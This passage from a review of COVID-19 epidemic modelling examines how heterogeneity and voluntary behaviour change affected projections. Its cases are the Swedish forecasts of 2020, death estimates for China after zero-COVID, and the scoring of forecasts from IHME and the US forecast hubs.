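Evidence from contact surveys and from Manaus points to a lasting CV between 0.5 and 1. A CV in that range would lower the no-action projection by between a tenth and a half, to roughly 280,000 to 480,000 deaths. Gomes and colleagues' estimate is near the bottom of that range. For England alone, without any measures, their uniform model gives 460,000 deaths and their model with variable susceptibility gives 225,000, or about 265,000 when scaled up to 66 million people.

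These totals assume that the IFR stays the same. If the people with the most contacts are mainly young, as in Britton and colleagues' model, variation in contacts would reduce infections most among older people, and deaths would fall proportionally more than infections. Outbreaks in care homes would have the opposite effect, because residents have a high risk of dying and cannot easily avoid contact with staff.

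Even with a correction of this size, doing nothing would have looked intolerable. In Gomes and colleagues' simulations, variation cuts deaths in England on the worst day from about 16,000 to 6,000, which is still five times the actual peak. Report 9 projected that demand for critical care would be more than thirty times supply, and the same proportional cut would have left it at about eleven times supply.

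Variation makes a larger proportional difference when restrictions hold R just above 1. If R is 1.3 throughout the epidemic, 42% of a uniform population of 66 million catch the virus and about 250,000 people die. With a CV of 1 in susceptibility, those figures fall to 23% and about 140,000. This error could therefore have affected Report 9's mitigation scenarios proportionally more than its no-action figure, but half the deaths in its best mitigation scenario would still be about 130,000.

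## How changing behaviour affects a projection: Sweden in 2020 and China in 2022

Differences between people might have halved the deaths in an unchecked epidemic, but people can also change their behaviour. The basic SIR model keeps the transmission rate β constant, and many projections of 2020 changed it only when a government introduced or lifted a measure. But people also respond to the news, and some stay at home before anyone tells them to. A model that leaves this out will usually project too many deaths in the first wave and too early an end to the epidemic.

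### How a response to deaths produces a plateau

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, added a simple rule to the SEIR model. They made transmission fall as daily deaths rise:

transmission rate = β / (1 + (δ/δc)^k).

Here δ (delta) is the number of deaths a day, and δc is the number at which people have halved transmission. The exponent k describes how sharply they react. When k is 1, caution builds up gradually. When k is 4, people hardly react until deaths approach δc, and then they react strongly. The effective reproduction number becomes

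R = R0·s / (1 + (δ/δc)^k).

At first there are few deaths, so R is close to R0 and infections grow exponentially. As deaths rise, people become more careful and R falls. If it drops below 1, deaths decline, people relax and R rises again. The epidemic therefore settles near R = 1, although most people are still susceptible. Setting R to 1 and s to about 1 gives the number of daily deaths at which it settles:

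δ = δc·(R0 − 1)^(1/k).

Weitz and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million with an R0 of 3, an IFR of 1% and, in their main example, a δc of 50 deaths a day. The table also shows the plateau that the formula gives for other values of R0.

| k | Daily deaths at R0 = 2 | R0 = 3 | R0 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 50 | 71 | 87 |
| 4 | 50 | 59 | 66 |

With a k of 2 and an R0 of 3, about 7,100 people catch the virus each day on the plateau. At that rate, the population would take more than two years to reach the herd immunity threshold, and about 7,000 people would die in the first 100 days. With a fixed transmission rate, the final-size equation gives 94,000 deaths for the same virus and population, and most of them would occur within a few months.

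The plateau in daily deaths does not depend on the IFR, unlike the death toll in a no-action projection. A virus half as deadly infects twice as many people before they react, so daily deaths stay the same until immunity builds up. When people react, the death toll depends mainly on how many daily deaths they tolerate and how long they wait for a vaccine, neither of which anyone could have measured in March 2020.

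This kind of response also limits the effect of errors. Extra transmission causes more deaths, which make people more careful, so small differences in transmission do not keep compounding the way they do in Krapivsky and Redner's model.

The rule explains why total cases rose in a straight line in spring 2020 better than a critical number of contacts does, because it brings R close to 1 from a wide range of starting points. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* makes the same case and gives the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa as an earlier example. Cases there stayed well below the predictions of models that included containment measures but not people's uncoordinated changes in behaviour.

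People react to deaths that result from infections weeks earlier. When Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before death to their model, the plateau turned into a series of waves, with longer delays producing larger waves. When they let people respond to total deaths so far as well as recent ones, deaths fell quickly after the peak, because the total never goes down.

Weitz and colleagues then compared these models with deaths and Google mobility data from 17 US states up to June 2020. Deaths often levelled off or fell much more slowly than they had risen, as the simple rule predicts. But in most states people began to move around more before deaths peaked, whereas under the rule they should have stayed cautious until then. The researchers reproduced this pattern by assuming that people grew tired of distancing while masks and other precautions made each contact safer.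 They present that version as a proof of concept, because it has more adjustable parameters than the simple rule and mobility data don't measure how careful people are once they leave home.

None of these models includes chance or a contact network, the two features that critics asked for. A modeller could therefore include changing behaviour without adding either.

### The projection of 96,000 deaths in Sweden

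In spring 2020 Sweden closed its high schools and universities, advised people over 70 to limit their contacts, and asked anyone with symptoms to stay at home. Restaurants, bars and schools for younger children stayed open, and many people outside Sweden expected a disaster.

In April, researchers at Uppsala University and elsewhere published a preprint projecting the results of this policy. They used a stochastic, individual-based model that drew on the same Imperial work as Report 9. It simulated all 10.09 million residents of Sweden in households, schools and workplaces. They estimated the initial number of infections from intensive-care admissions in the second half of March, assuming that about one infection in 113 led to intensive care. They ran the model with two doubling times for infections, three days based on European data and five days based on the growth in Swedish deaths.

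The simulated Swedes followed official policy closely. Students aged 15 to 22 stopped attending classes, people over 70 cut their contacts at work and in the community by 75%, and 90% of people with symptoms isolated at home. But healthy people between 22 and 70 went on working and socialising as before.

Under these assumptions, half of the susceptible population would catch the virus within 30 days of 21 March if infections doubled every three days, and within 37 days if they doubled every five. Demand for intensive care would peak in early May at more than 40 times Sweden's pre-pandemic capacity. The team projected a median of 96,000 deaths by about 1 July, with a 95% interval of 52,000 to 183,000.

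The preprint's abstract and discussion give 96,000 as the projected death toll under Sweden's policy at the time, but a summary of the findings gives it as the toll without mitigation, which that policy would reduce by about 15%. If the summary is right, the projection under the policy was about 82,000 deaths.

*COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden in response to non-pharmaceutical mitigation* (2020), by a second Swedish group, Sjödin, Johansson and colleagues, extended the SEIR compartmental model with three age groups, hospital and intensive care, and travel between municipalities. It estimated 40,000 to 70,000 deaths by 1 September without any measures. The abstract gives 41,000, excluding deaths that a shortage of intensive-care beds might cause. Those deaths probably account for much of the range.

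International SOS (2020), a company that monitors health risks for travellers, listed 5,333 Swedish deaths on 1 July. The Local, an English-language news site, reported an official total of 5,817 on 26 August.

| Projection | Type of model | Assumed measures | Projected deaths | Official deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala | Individual-based, with chance | Current policy | 96,000 by about 1 July | 5,333 |
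| Uppsala | Individual-based, with chance | Strictest measures from 10 April | About 32,000 by about 1 July | 5,333 |
| Sjödin and colleagues | Compartmental | None | 40,000 to 70,000 by 1 September | 5,817 |

The official count was too low, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. Sjödin and colleagues estimated from deaths of all causes that the true COVID-19 death toll could be about 40% higher than the confirmed one, which would raise the July figure to about 7,500.

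The two models' high death totals differ mainly because their IFRs differ. In Sjödin and colleagues' scenario without measures, the IFR was 0.46%, so 41,000 deaths mean that about 88% of the population caught the virus. The Uppsala projection of 96,000 deaths is 0.95% of the population, so its IFR must have been at least that high even if everyone caught the virus. Once again, a compartmental model and an individual-based simulation both projected that nearly everyone would be infected, but gave different death totals.

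The Uppsala interval of 52,000 to 183,000 reflected uncertainty about the IFR, which the team had taken from Chinese data and adjusted for age. It did not include uncertainty about how people would behave. The team repeated the simulation 100 times for the faster doubling time, but this could not reveal that uncertainty because healthy adults under 70 carried on as normal in every run.

### What the follow-up changed

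Two members of the Uppsala team, Lynn Kamerlin and Peter Kasson, soon revised the analysis in *Managing Coronavirus Disease 2019 Spread With Voluntary Public Health Measures* (2020). They kept the individual-based approach but added people who isolated themselves voluntarily, and compared the results with Swedish data for April. The simulations in which large parts of the population isolated voluntarily came closest to reported deaths.

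Kasson acknowledged in Uppsala University's *Voluntary measures to prevent Coronavirus infection were very effective* (2020) that the team had "expected many more deaths and hospitalisations than what actually occurred". Kamerlin cited studies of people's movements suggesting that at least a third of Swedes had reduced their exposure at work and in other social situations.

Adding voluntary isolation to the model removed only part of the discrepancy. *Lack of COVID-19 Lockdown Increased Deaths in Sweden, Analysis Concludes* (Barney, 2020) reports that it reduced the projected need for intensive care from 40 times pre-pandemic capacity to five times. Sweden roughly doubled its capacity, so the revised model still implied a severe shortage, which did not happen. Kamerlin and Kasson attributed the difference partly to doctors' decisions about whom to admit. Older patients with confirmed COVID-19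 were more likely to die than to enter intensive care, which suggests that doctors considered patients' chances of recovery. That is plausible, but the model may also have overestimated how many people became seriously ill.

Kamerlin and Kasson concluded that mild rules combined with voluntary caution had worked about as well as strict rules introduced late, but had led to more deaths than strict rules introduced early. They also concluded that this approach depended on the public's continued willingness to cooperate. By 15 May, Sweden had 35 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 9.3 in Denmark, 5.2 in Finland and 4.7 in Norway.

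Officials who had run the response judged it more favourably. In *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*, Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023) argue that recommendations limited illness and death about as well as strict legal measures did in comparable countries. The comparison with Sweden's neighbours in spring 2020 does not support this, although the countries may also have differed in how many infected travellers arrived before anyone acted.

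Voluntary caution may also have depended on what governments did. *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland* suggests that international news and growing fear of the disease may have led Swedes to stay at home. Alarming projections were part of that news, so they may have helped to prevent the projected outcome.

### A failed model or a failed assumption

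Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed the Swedish projections in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*. They found 52 studies from 2020 that met their criteria, but only 12 passed their assessment for bias. They also scored four that had failed, all reports from Sweden's public health agency, because these had influenced policy.

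They measured error as the average gap between the predicted and actual numbers, as a percentage of the actual number. According to the abstract, four studies had errors below 20%. In the detailed results, the best four had errors of 14%, 18%, 22% and 23%, so only two were below 20%. The errors of 14% and 22% came from two versions of Sjödin and colleagues' model.

| Quantity | Model | Average error |
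|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care patients, Stockholm | Sjödin and colleagues, published version | 14% |
| Intensive-care patients, Stockholm | Sjödin and colleagues, preprint | 22% |
| Intensive-care patients, Stockholm | Three public health agency reports | 224% to 346% |
| Intensive-care patients, Stockholm | Uppsala preprint | 868% |
| Intensive-care patients, Stockholm | Uppsala follow-up | 931% |
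| Total deaths, Sweden | Best of five models | 18% |
| Total deaths, Sweden | Worst of five models | 390% |

The follow-up's poor score is surprising because Kamerlin and Kasson had added voluntary isolation to bring the model closer to the data. Gerlee and colleagues probably scored a scenario with little voluntary isolation, since they found the follow-up's curve almost identical to the preprint's.

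The good scores for Sjödin and colleagues are weaker evidence of predictive skill than they appear, because much of what the model projected had already happened. The preprint that Gerlee and colleagues scored used data up to the peak in intensive care, and the published version used data up to the end of May. An earlier draft, fitted to deaths up to 25 March, had projected a peak of 5,000 to 9,000 critical-care patients with isolation of the elderly and intermediate distancing. In the published scenario that fitted the data, the peak was just above 500.

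Patrick Bryant and Arne Elofsson's model, one of the two earliest in that comparison, produced the best forecast of deaths. It used data on people's movements in 11 European countries to estimate how transmission was changing, which gave it current information about behaviour. This one success does not prove that mobility data improve forecasts.

One reading of the Uppsala projection is that the model failed. The team called its results predictions and wrote that their value would become much clearer within two weeks, and that a gap between the model and events would reveal errors in the data or in current knowledge of the virus. The official death toll was about one-eighteenth of the projected median and far below the bottom of the interval. Even under the strictest measures considered, which went well beyond Swedish policy, the model projected about six times as many deaths as Sweden reported.

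The other reading is that the projection showed what might happen if Swedes did only what the government asked. They did more, so the outcome does not show what would have happened if they had not. This also helps to explain why the scenario with the strictest measures was wrong. In the model, those measures started on 10 April, after the virus had spread for weeks among people who had not changed their habits. Real Swedes had begun to travel and go to work less in March.

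The second reading explains the error more convincingly, but it does not excuse the forecast. Report 9 at least called its no-action scenario unlikely. The Uppsala team labelled its scenario "current strategy", which readers would naturally take as a forecast. Gerlee and colleagues found the same confusion between scenarios and forecasts in other Swedish studies. Sjödin and colleagues, for example, set out to create scenarios but used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times.

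A good fit obtained by adjusting behaviour afterwards is also weak evidence that behaviour was the cause, because reducing contacts can shrink almost any modelled epidemic. Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér (2022), in *COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden*, point out that Sjödin and colleagues' best-fitting scenario cut contacts by 56% among people under 60 and by 98% among those aged 60 to 79. They consider 98% unrealistic, since many people in that group still had jobs. Even with these cuts, about 30% of people in the model had been infected after the first wave, while antibody tests suggested around 10%.

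### Whether behaviour explains Sweden's later waves

Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér doubt that behaviour alone can explain what happened in Stockholm between September 2020 and May 2021. They chose this period because restrictions hardly changed and testing was widely available. Their SEIR model with age groups matched reported cases in September and October, but its projected cases then rose to about three times the actual number.

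For changes in behaviour alone to make the model fit, contacts had to fall almost continuously, and by May 2021 they had to be about 50% lower than in September. Google's data did not show such a decline. Contacts had to fall by around 30% before Christmas, when visits to workplaces fell by only about 10%. They had to fall sharply again between February and May, when people were moving around more.

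The model fitted well with constant contacts if 65% of people were immune to the original virus from the start and 56% to the alpha variant. Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér call this "artificial pre-immunity", because it can stand in for differences between people. They also suggest that earlier influenza infections gave some people real protection, but this is much more speculative.

Their argument is a reasonable challenge to the view that behaviour explains every rise and fall. But they chose the levels of immunity by hand to match the curve, so the close fit is not independent evidence. Mobility data also miss changes such as smaller groups at restaurant tables or more distance between colleagues. The model also kept transmission constant across the seasons, although respiratory infections decline in spring in most years.

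The challenge is weaker for the first wave, which they left out partly because people's contacts had changed so much. Suppose 65% of Stockholm's population had been immune from the start and R had begun at 2.5 among everyone else. An unchecked wave would have infected 89% of the remaining 35%, or 31% of the city. But only about 11% of the city had antibodies in early June 2020, so something other than immunity must have stopped the wave, most likely a large fall in contacts.

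Differences between people also cannot by themselves explain the gap between projected and recorded deaths. Even if accounting for them halved the Uppsala projection, it would still be 48,000 deaths, nine times the official toll.

### China after zero-COVID

Sweden could not test a no-action projection because its people changed their behaviour. China came much closer to providing a test. From January 2020 it had controlled the virus with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns, a policy known as zero-COVID. It ended the policy on 7 December 2022, when the highly contagious omicron variant was already spreading.

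*Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the population caught the virus between 16 December and 19 January. The final-size equation gives the same share for an R0 of 2.6. Many people probably became more careful, but deaths usually occur weeks after infection, so most people had already caught the virus by the time deaths could have frightened the public.

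China's Omicron wave in 2022 spread largely uncontrolled through a huge population, and researchers estimated its death toll with several kinds of model. It differed from the no-action scenario for Britain because Omicron spread more easily than the original virus and most Chinese adults had received vaccines.

| Method | Published | COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmental model with age groups and chance | May 2022 | 1.55 million |
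| Compartmental model with age groups and linked regions | December 2022 | 0.80 to 1.09 million |
| Final-size equations with age groups | 2023 | 1.44 million |
| Individual-based model | 2023 | 1.18 million |
| Individual-based model | 2023 | 1.41 million (95% interval 1.14 to 1.73 million) |
| IFRs from Hong Kong | 2023 | 249,000 |
| IFRs from South Korea | 2023 | 153,000 |

The final-size equations came within 2% of one individual-based model and within about 20% of the other, so households, workplaces and chance made little difference to the total. The two lowest estimates, by John Ioannidis, Francesco Zonta and Michael Levitt, differ from the rest mainly in the infection fatality rate (IFR). If 90% of China's 1.41 billion people caught the virus, 1.44 million deaths imply an IFR of about 0.11%, while 249,000 and 153,000 deaths imply about 0.02% and 0.01%. Raising the share infected from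 90% to 100% would add only a ninth to the deaths, which is too little to close this gap.

Fung and colleagues warn that IFRs from Hong Kong or South Korea may be too low for poorer parts of China, where people have less access to health care. Grouping everyone over 65 or 70 together can also make estimates too low, because the risk of death rises steeply among the very old.

China officially reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths between 9 December and 30 January, but counted only those in hospitals, so researchers have tried to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Fung and colleagues found four national estimates.

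| Evidence | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Online searches about mourning and funerals | December to February | 713,000 |
| Obituaries from academic institutions, city residents only | December and January | 917,000 (95% interval 425,000 to 1.45 million) |
| Survey asking about deaths in the family | December and January | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries and online searches, people aged 30 and over | December and January | 1.87 million (95% interval 0.71 to 4.43 million) |

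The estimates of 1.18 to 1.44 million COVID-19 deaths fall within this range, and the two lowest are well below it. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Fung and colleagues rated all four national studies as having a high risk of bias, with scores below 6 out of 10. None had access to national death records. Academics receive better health care than most people, and online searches can change for reasons unrelated to deaths. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full.

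The best evidence comes from two studies of official death records in Shanghai, which both scored 10 out of 10. In a town of 66,703 people, 317 died in December and January, 154% more than the 125 the researchers expected. In one district, 20,990 people died between 7 December and 23 February, 174% more than the expected 7,651.

The district's baseline came mostly from the zero-COVID years, when deaths may have been unusually low. One of the national studies estimated that China had 1.48 million (about 6%) fewer deaths than expected in that period. If the baseline were raised to match, deaths in the district would still be about 160% above it.

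The survey-based study estimated that 1.35 million people in China would have died in December and January without the epidemic. If COVID-19 had killed 153,000 to 249,000 people, it would have raised national deaths by only 11% to 18%. Two parts of one city cannot represent all of China, and excess deaths are not the same as COVID-19 deaths, but a difference this large makes the lowest estimates hard to believe. The records are much less useful for choosing between 1.18 and 1.44 million deaths, and none of the national studies is precise enough to do so.

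## How the models scored against what happened

China's death toll is too uncertain for us to judge which plausible estimate is most accurate. Reported deaths and cases in other countries allow a sharper test, because research groups issued millions of dated forecasts that can be compared with the counts.

Projections are harder to score because comparing them with what happened is fair only if their assumptions about policy, behaviour and the virus came true.

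### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is the absolute error, the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a model forecasts 100 deaths and 150 people die, the absolute error is 50. Dividing the error by the outcome gives a percentage, which can be compared between large and small countries. Neither measure accounts for how confident the forecaster was.

Interval coverage is how often the outcome falls inside a forecaster's prediction intervals. Over many forecasts, the 50% intervals should contain the outcome half the time and the 95% intervals 95% of the time. If they contain it less often, the forecaster was overconfident. But coverage alone isn't enough to judge a forecaster, who could get perfect 50% coverage by giving an absurdly wide interval for half the weeks and one that could not contain the outcome for the rest.

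Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a measure that rewards both accuracy and honest uncertainty. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·(distance of the outcome outside the interval).

The first term penalises wide intervals and the second penalises misses. A miss costs more when the forecaster claimed to be nearly certain, because α is then small. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median forecast m. For an outcome y,

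WIS = (½·|y − m| + Σ (α/2)·IS) / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three forecasters all expect 100 deaths next week. The first gives only that number. The second gives a 50% interval of 90 to 110 and a 90% interval of 80 to 120. The third gives wider intervals, 70 to 130 and 40 to 160. If 150 people die, the second forecaster's interval scores are 20 + 4·40 = 180 for the 50% interval and 40 + 20·30 = 640 for the 90% interval. The second forecaster's weighted interval score (WIS) is then (25 + 45 + 32)/2.5 = 40.8.

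| Forecast | WIS if 105 people die | WIS if 150 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with no interval | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 100, with narrow intervals | 3.8 | 40.8 |
| 100, with wide intervals | 9.4 | 26.4 |

When a forecast is a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error. Narrow intervals score better than wide ones when the outcome is close to the forecast, and worse when it is far away. On average, forecasters score best by reporting what they believe.

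Other scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of how many beds a hospital will need, one centred on about 60 and the other on about 80. The hospital turns out to need 190. The WIS ranks the higher forecast first because it was closer. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the exact outcome, ranks the lower one first because it was more spread out. Neither forecast would have helped the hospital much, since the pessimistic scenario was 128 beds in the higher forecast and 118 in the lower.

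### The IHME model and its revisions

The first model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) was one of the most influential of the pandemic, but critics soon complained that its death forecasts were too low. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024), IHME had rejected SEIR models because they assumed random mixing and predicted millions of US deaths. IHME instead fitted a curve to death rates. In late March 2020 it forecast about 81,000 US deaths over the next four months, then lowered the forecast to about 60,000 in early April. The United States passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April.

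The error came largely from the shape of IHME's curve. The curve was symmetrical, so daily deaths had to fall as quickly as they had risen, and the final total had to be twice the number of deaths recorded by the peak. The United States had recorded about 30,000 deaths when the daily number levelled off in mid-April, which implied a total of about 60,000. Daily deaths then fell much more slowly than they had risen.

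The IHME model's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow. Sudhakar and colleagues explain that IHME fitted cumulative death rates as if each day's error were independent of the previous day's, the same mistake that King and colleagues had demonstrated with Ebola. A group at the University of Texas corrected this by fitting daily deaths. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) compared four models' forecasts of the next day's deaths in US states, including these two models. Only the Texas model's 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the outcomes.

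IHME's forecasts were sometimes too high. Its 31 March forecast for intensive-care beds in New York was far too high at first and then too low, and in California it predicted a peak that never came. In *A case study in model failure*, Chin, Samia and colleagues examined New York in more detail, using four models' predictions of daily deaths and IHME's predictions of intensive-care use.

In early May IHME, which had initially rejected compartmental models, switched to a hybrid that combined a curve for recent deaths with an SEIR model. Its projection for early August rose from about 72,000 deaths to about 134,000, closer to the actual count of about 157,000. The SEIR equations may not explain all of the improvement, because IHME also had new data by May and many states were reopening. A third version at the end of May kept the SEIR equations but replaced the curve with more flexible splines.

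### Death forecasts outside the United States

IHME researchers later compared the third version of their model with its rivals in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021). They screened 386 public models and found seven that covered many countries and had dated archives of their forecasts. Five of the seven, including IHME's, used some form of SEIR model.

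For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after 12 weeks. SIKJalpha, a model from the University of Southern California that lets infection rates vary over time, had the lowest 12-week error, at 23.7%. IHME's model had an error of 24.6%, and Delphi, an SEIR model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the highest, at 36.4%.

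These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because a forecast of total deaths includes all the deaths that have already happened. If a country has had 10,000 deaths and will have 1,000 more, a model that forecasts 2,000 more overestimates future deaths by 100% but total deaths by only 9%.

Compartmental models were too pessimistic in some months and too optimistic in others, which weakens the claim that they exaggerate. Six weeks ahead, the October forecasts from Delphi and from another SEIR-type model, built at the University of California, Los Angeles, were too low by a median of 9.2% and 10.2%. Many models did not anticipate the winter wave in the Northern Hemisphere. In earlier months, several had greatly overestimated deaths, especially in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

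The timing of peaks was hard to predict, as Castro and colleagues' analysis of Spain would suggest. The median error was eight days for forecasts made a week before the peak in deaths and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. Models tended to put the peak about a week too early.

Friedman and colleagues were judging their own team's model, although they published their data and code. A separate group at Imperial College London also judged its own projections, made with a much simpler method. In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023) combined three models that estimated the current reproduction number from reported deaths, one of which also used cases. They then projected deaths by assuming that transmission would stay much the same. They did this every week between March and November 2020, for up to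 81 countries.

| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 56.3% | 45.6% |
| Average error, as a multiple of actual deaths | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Forecasts with an error smaller than actual deaths | 91.1% | 66.0% |

Coverage averaged close to the ideal 50% at both horizons, which is impressive for models with so little detail, but it varied widely. At four weeks, its standard deviation across countries and weeks was 41 percentage points, so the intervals often contained nearly all the outcomes or almost none. A few enormous errors raised the average four-week error, particularly in early 2020, when countries were introducing restrictions that the models did not predict.

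Bhatia and colleagues also compared their one-week forecasts with a naive forecast that the recent average would continue. Their models were more accurate in about three-quarters of the weeks when deaths were definitely growing or definitely falling. When the trend was unclear, the naive forecast was more accurate about three-quarters of the time. They judged the errors in their forecasts beyond four weeks to be unacceptably high.

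### The US Forecast Hub

The largest collection of forecasts is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in April 2020. It includes forecasts from more than 100 models, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. Every team used the same format and deadlines, so nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the result.

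The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behaviour might change, but most teams made explicit or implicit assumptions about those changes instead. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covered 28 models, and only seven of them explicitly assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

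Cramer and colleagues scored 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths, covering 55 places and 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Accuracy varied greatly, both between models and from week to week. The hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts, was more accurate overall than any model in it.

Combining forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. If one model forecasts 80 deaths, another forecasts 140 and the outcome is 100, their errors are 20 and 40, but the average forecast of 110 has an error of 10. Combining forecasts does not correct a mistake that all the models share, such as the assumption that a surge will not happen.

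Cases proved harder to forecast than deaths. Deaths usually come weeks after infection, so many of the deaths in the next few weeks will come from infections that have already happened, while next month's cases depend on what people do in the meantime. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Ensembles again did best, but forecasts were most overconfident when cases were rising and hospitals needed warning. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals.

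Forecasts were generally better for states than for counties. Chance may be part of the reason, since it matters more where there are few cases, but reporting is also more erratic in small counties.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* gives a harsher assessment. About two-thirds of the case models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same, and about a third did worse than extending a straight line. No type of model, including ensembles, was consistently better than the others across the waves. The result for ensembles may differ from those of the other two evaluations because this study used the average percentage error, which leaves out the prediction intervals, while the other two scored the whole range that each team gave.

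### Whether the Texas errors come from compartments

Sudhakar and colleagues make the most direct case against compartmental forecasts. They studied the University of Texas consortium's forecasts for the Austin area, which the consortium updated on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. They subtracted the actual numbers from the forecasts and compared periods when the outcome was rising with periods when it was falling. Their regressions give these average overestimates:

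| Forecast | When numbers were falling | When numbers were rising |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations, 1 day ahead | 20 | 29 |
| Hospitalisations, 10 days ahead | 25 | 63 |
| Hospitalisations, 20 days ahead | 43 | 169 |
| Intensive-care patients, 20 days ahead | 15 | 74 |
| Daily deaths, 20 days ahead | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The model clearly overestimated hospital demand, most of all during surges. This is a fault because the error was predictable enough for the forecasters to correct. The evidence for statistical significance is weaker than it looks, because the regressions treat forecasts as independent even though those made a few days apart cover much the same surge.

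Sudhakar and colleagues blame the errors on the compartmental framework, especially its assumption that people mix evenly. They extend their conclusions to every compartmental model built from differential equations. But they studied only one model and did not compare it with a stochastic or network model on the same data, so they could not show that the mixing assumption caused the errors.

By their own numbers, the forecasts were already about 20 patients too high one day ahead, even when hospitalisations were falling, which suggests that something else was wrong too. Uneven mixing can hardly change the number of hospital patients overnight, so a more likely cause is a poor match between the model's starting point and the hospital data.

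Changes in behavior explain the larger errors during surges more simply than mixing does. A model that assumes current growth will continue overshoots whenever people become more careful. Forecasts for Austin may have been especially prone to this because officials used the consortium's work to design staged restrictions, so a high forecast could have led to measures that kept patients out of hospital.

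Other compartmental models erred in the opposite direction. Some SEIR models underestimated deaths in October 2020, and one extended SEIR model forecast too few cases in India.

### Seventeen models of the same county

Giving many groups the same problem is a better way to find out whether the type of model matters. Shea, Borchering and colleagues did this in the summer of 2020 and reported the results in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023). They described an imaginary US county of 100,000 people that had recorded 180 cases and six deaths by 15 May. Sixteen groups with 17 models then projected the next six months under four strategies for reopening workplaces, with schools closed throughout.

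| Strategy | Combined median for infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed | 8,500 | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | 16,000 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

The models generally produced the same ranking of strategies, with the fewest infections under staying closed and the most under reopening at once. The projected numbers varied widely, and the differences between models were at least as large as the uncertainty within any one of them. Most individual projections had less than half the uncertainty of the combined projection. A county official who relied on one model would probably have chosen the same strategy as one who used all 17, but would have been far too sure about the number of hospital beds to prepare.

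Of the 17 models, ten were compartmental, five were individual-based, and the rest included a neural network. Shea and colleagues found no obvious link between the projections and the models' structure or assumptions. With so few models, they could have missed a modest effect, but they should have seen it if compartmental models had systematically projected far more deaths than individual-based ones.

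Some of the early disagreement came from how the strategies were defined. In the first round, groups counted the days of closure from different dates. One strategy also required cases to fall to 1% of their peak before workplaces reopened, which never happened in several of the models. After a discussion, the organisers clarified the definitions, raised the threshold to 5% and asked for new projections. The groups then agreed completely on how many days the "stay closed" strategy involved. Separate teams making projections in March 2020 had not gone through this process, so some of their differences may also have arisen because they interpreted words such as "lockdown" differently.

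Shea and colleagues checked the "stay closed" projection against 84 real counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until mid-November. The combined projection had a median of 73 deaths, compared with 48 in the counties. The middle half of the projection ran from 12 to 228 deaths, while that of the counties ran from 27 to 71.

The projection was about 50% too high at the median, and its range easily covered the results in the real counties. But the top of that range was 19 times the bottom, so this is weak evidence that the projection was accurate. The check also covers only one of the four strategies, so it does not confirm their ranking.

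None of these evaluations shows stochastic or network models outscoring deterministic ones. They also do not show that the two kinds are equally good, because no team ran the same model on the same data with and without chance or a contact network. The best-known results for individual-based models do not isolate these effects either. CovidSim matched Britain's first wave only after researchers had adjusted its inputs, and the simulation for Sweden failed mainly because of its assumptions about behaviour.

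### Scenarios for 2021 and Omicron

Shea and colleagues' project was one of several that led to the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has supplied projections to the CDC since December 2020. All its teams work from the same scenarios, with set assumptions about, for example, vaccination, restrictions and new variants. This removes one of the main reasons the projections of early 2020 differed. The hub completed 13 rounds of projections in little more than a year, and at the start of the Omicron wave it produced two sets of results just over two weeks apart.

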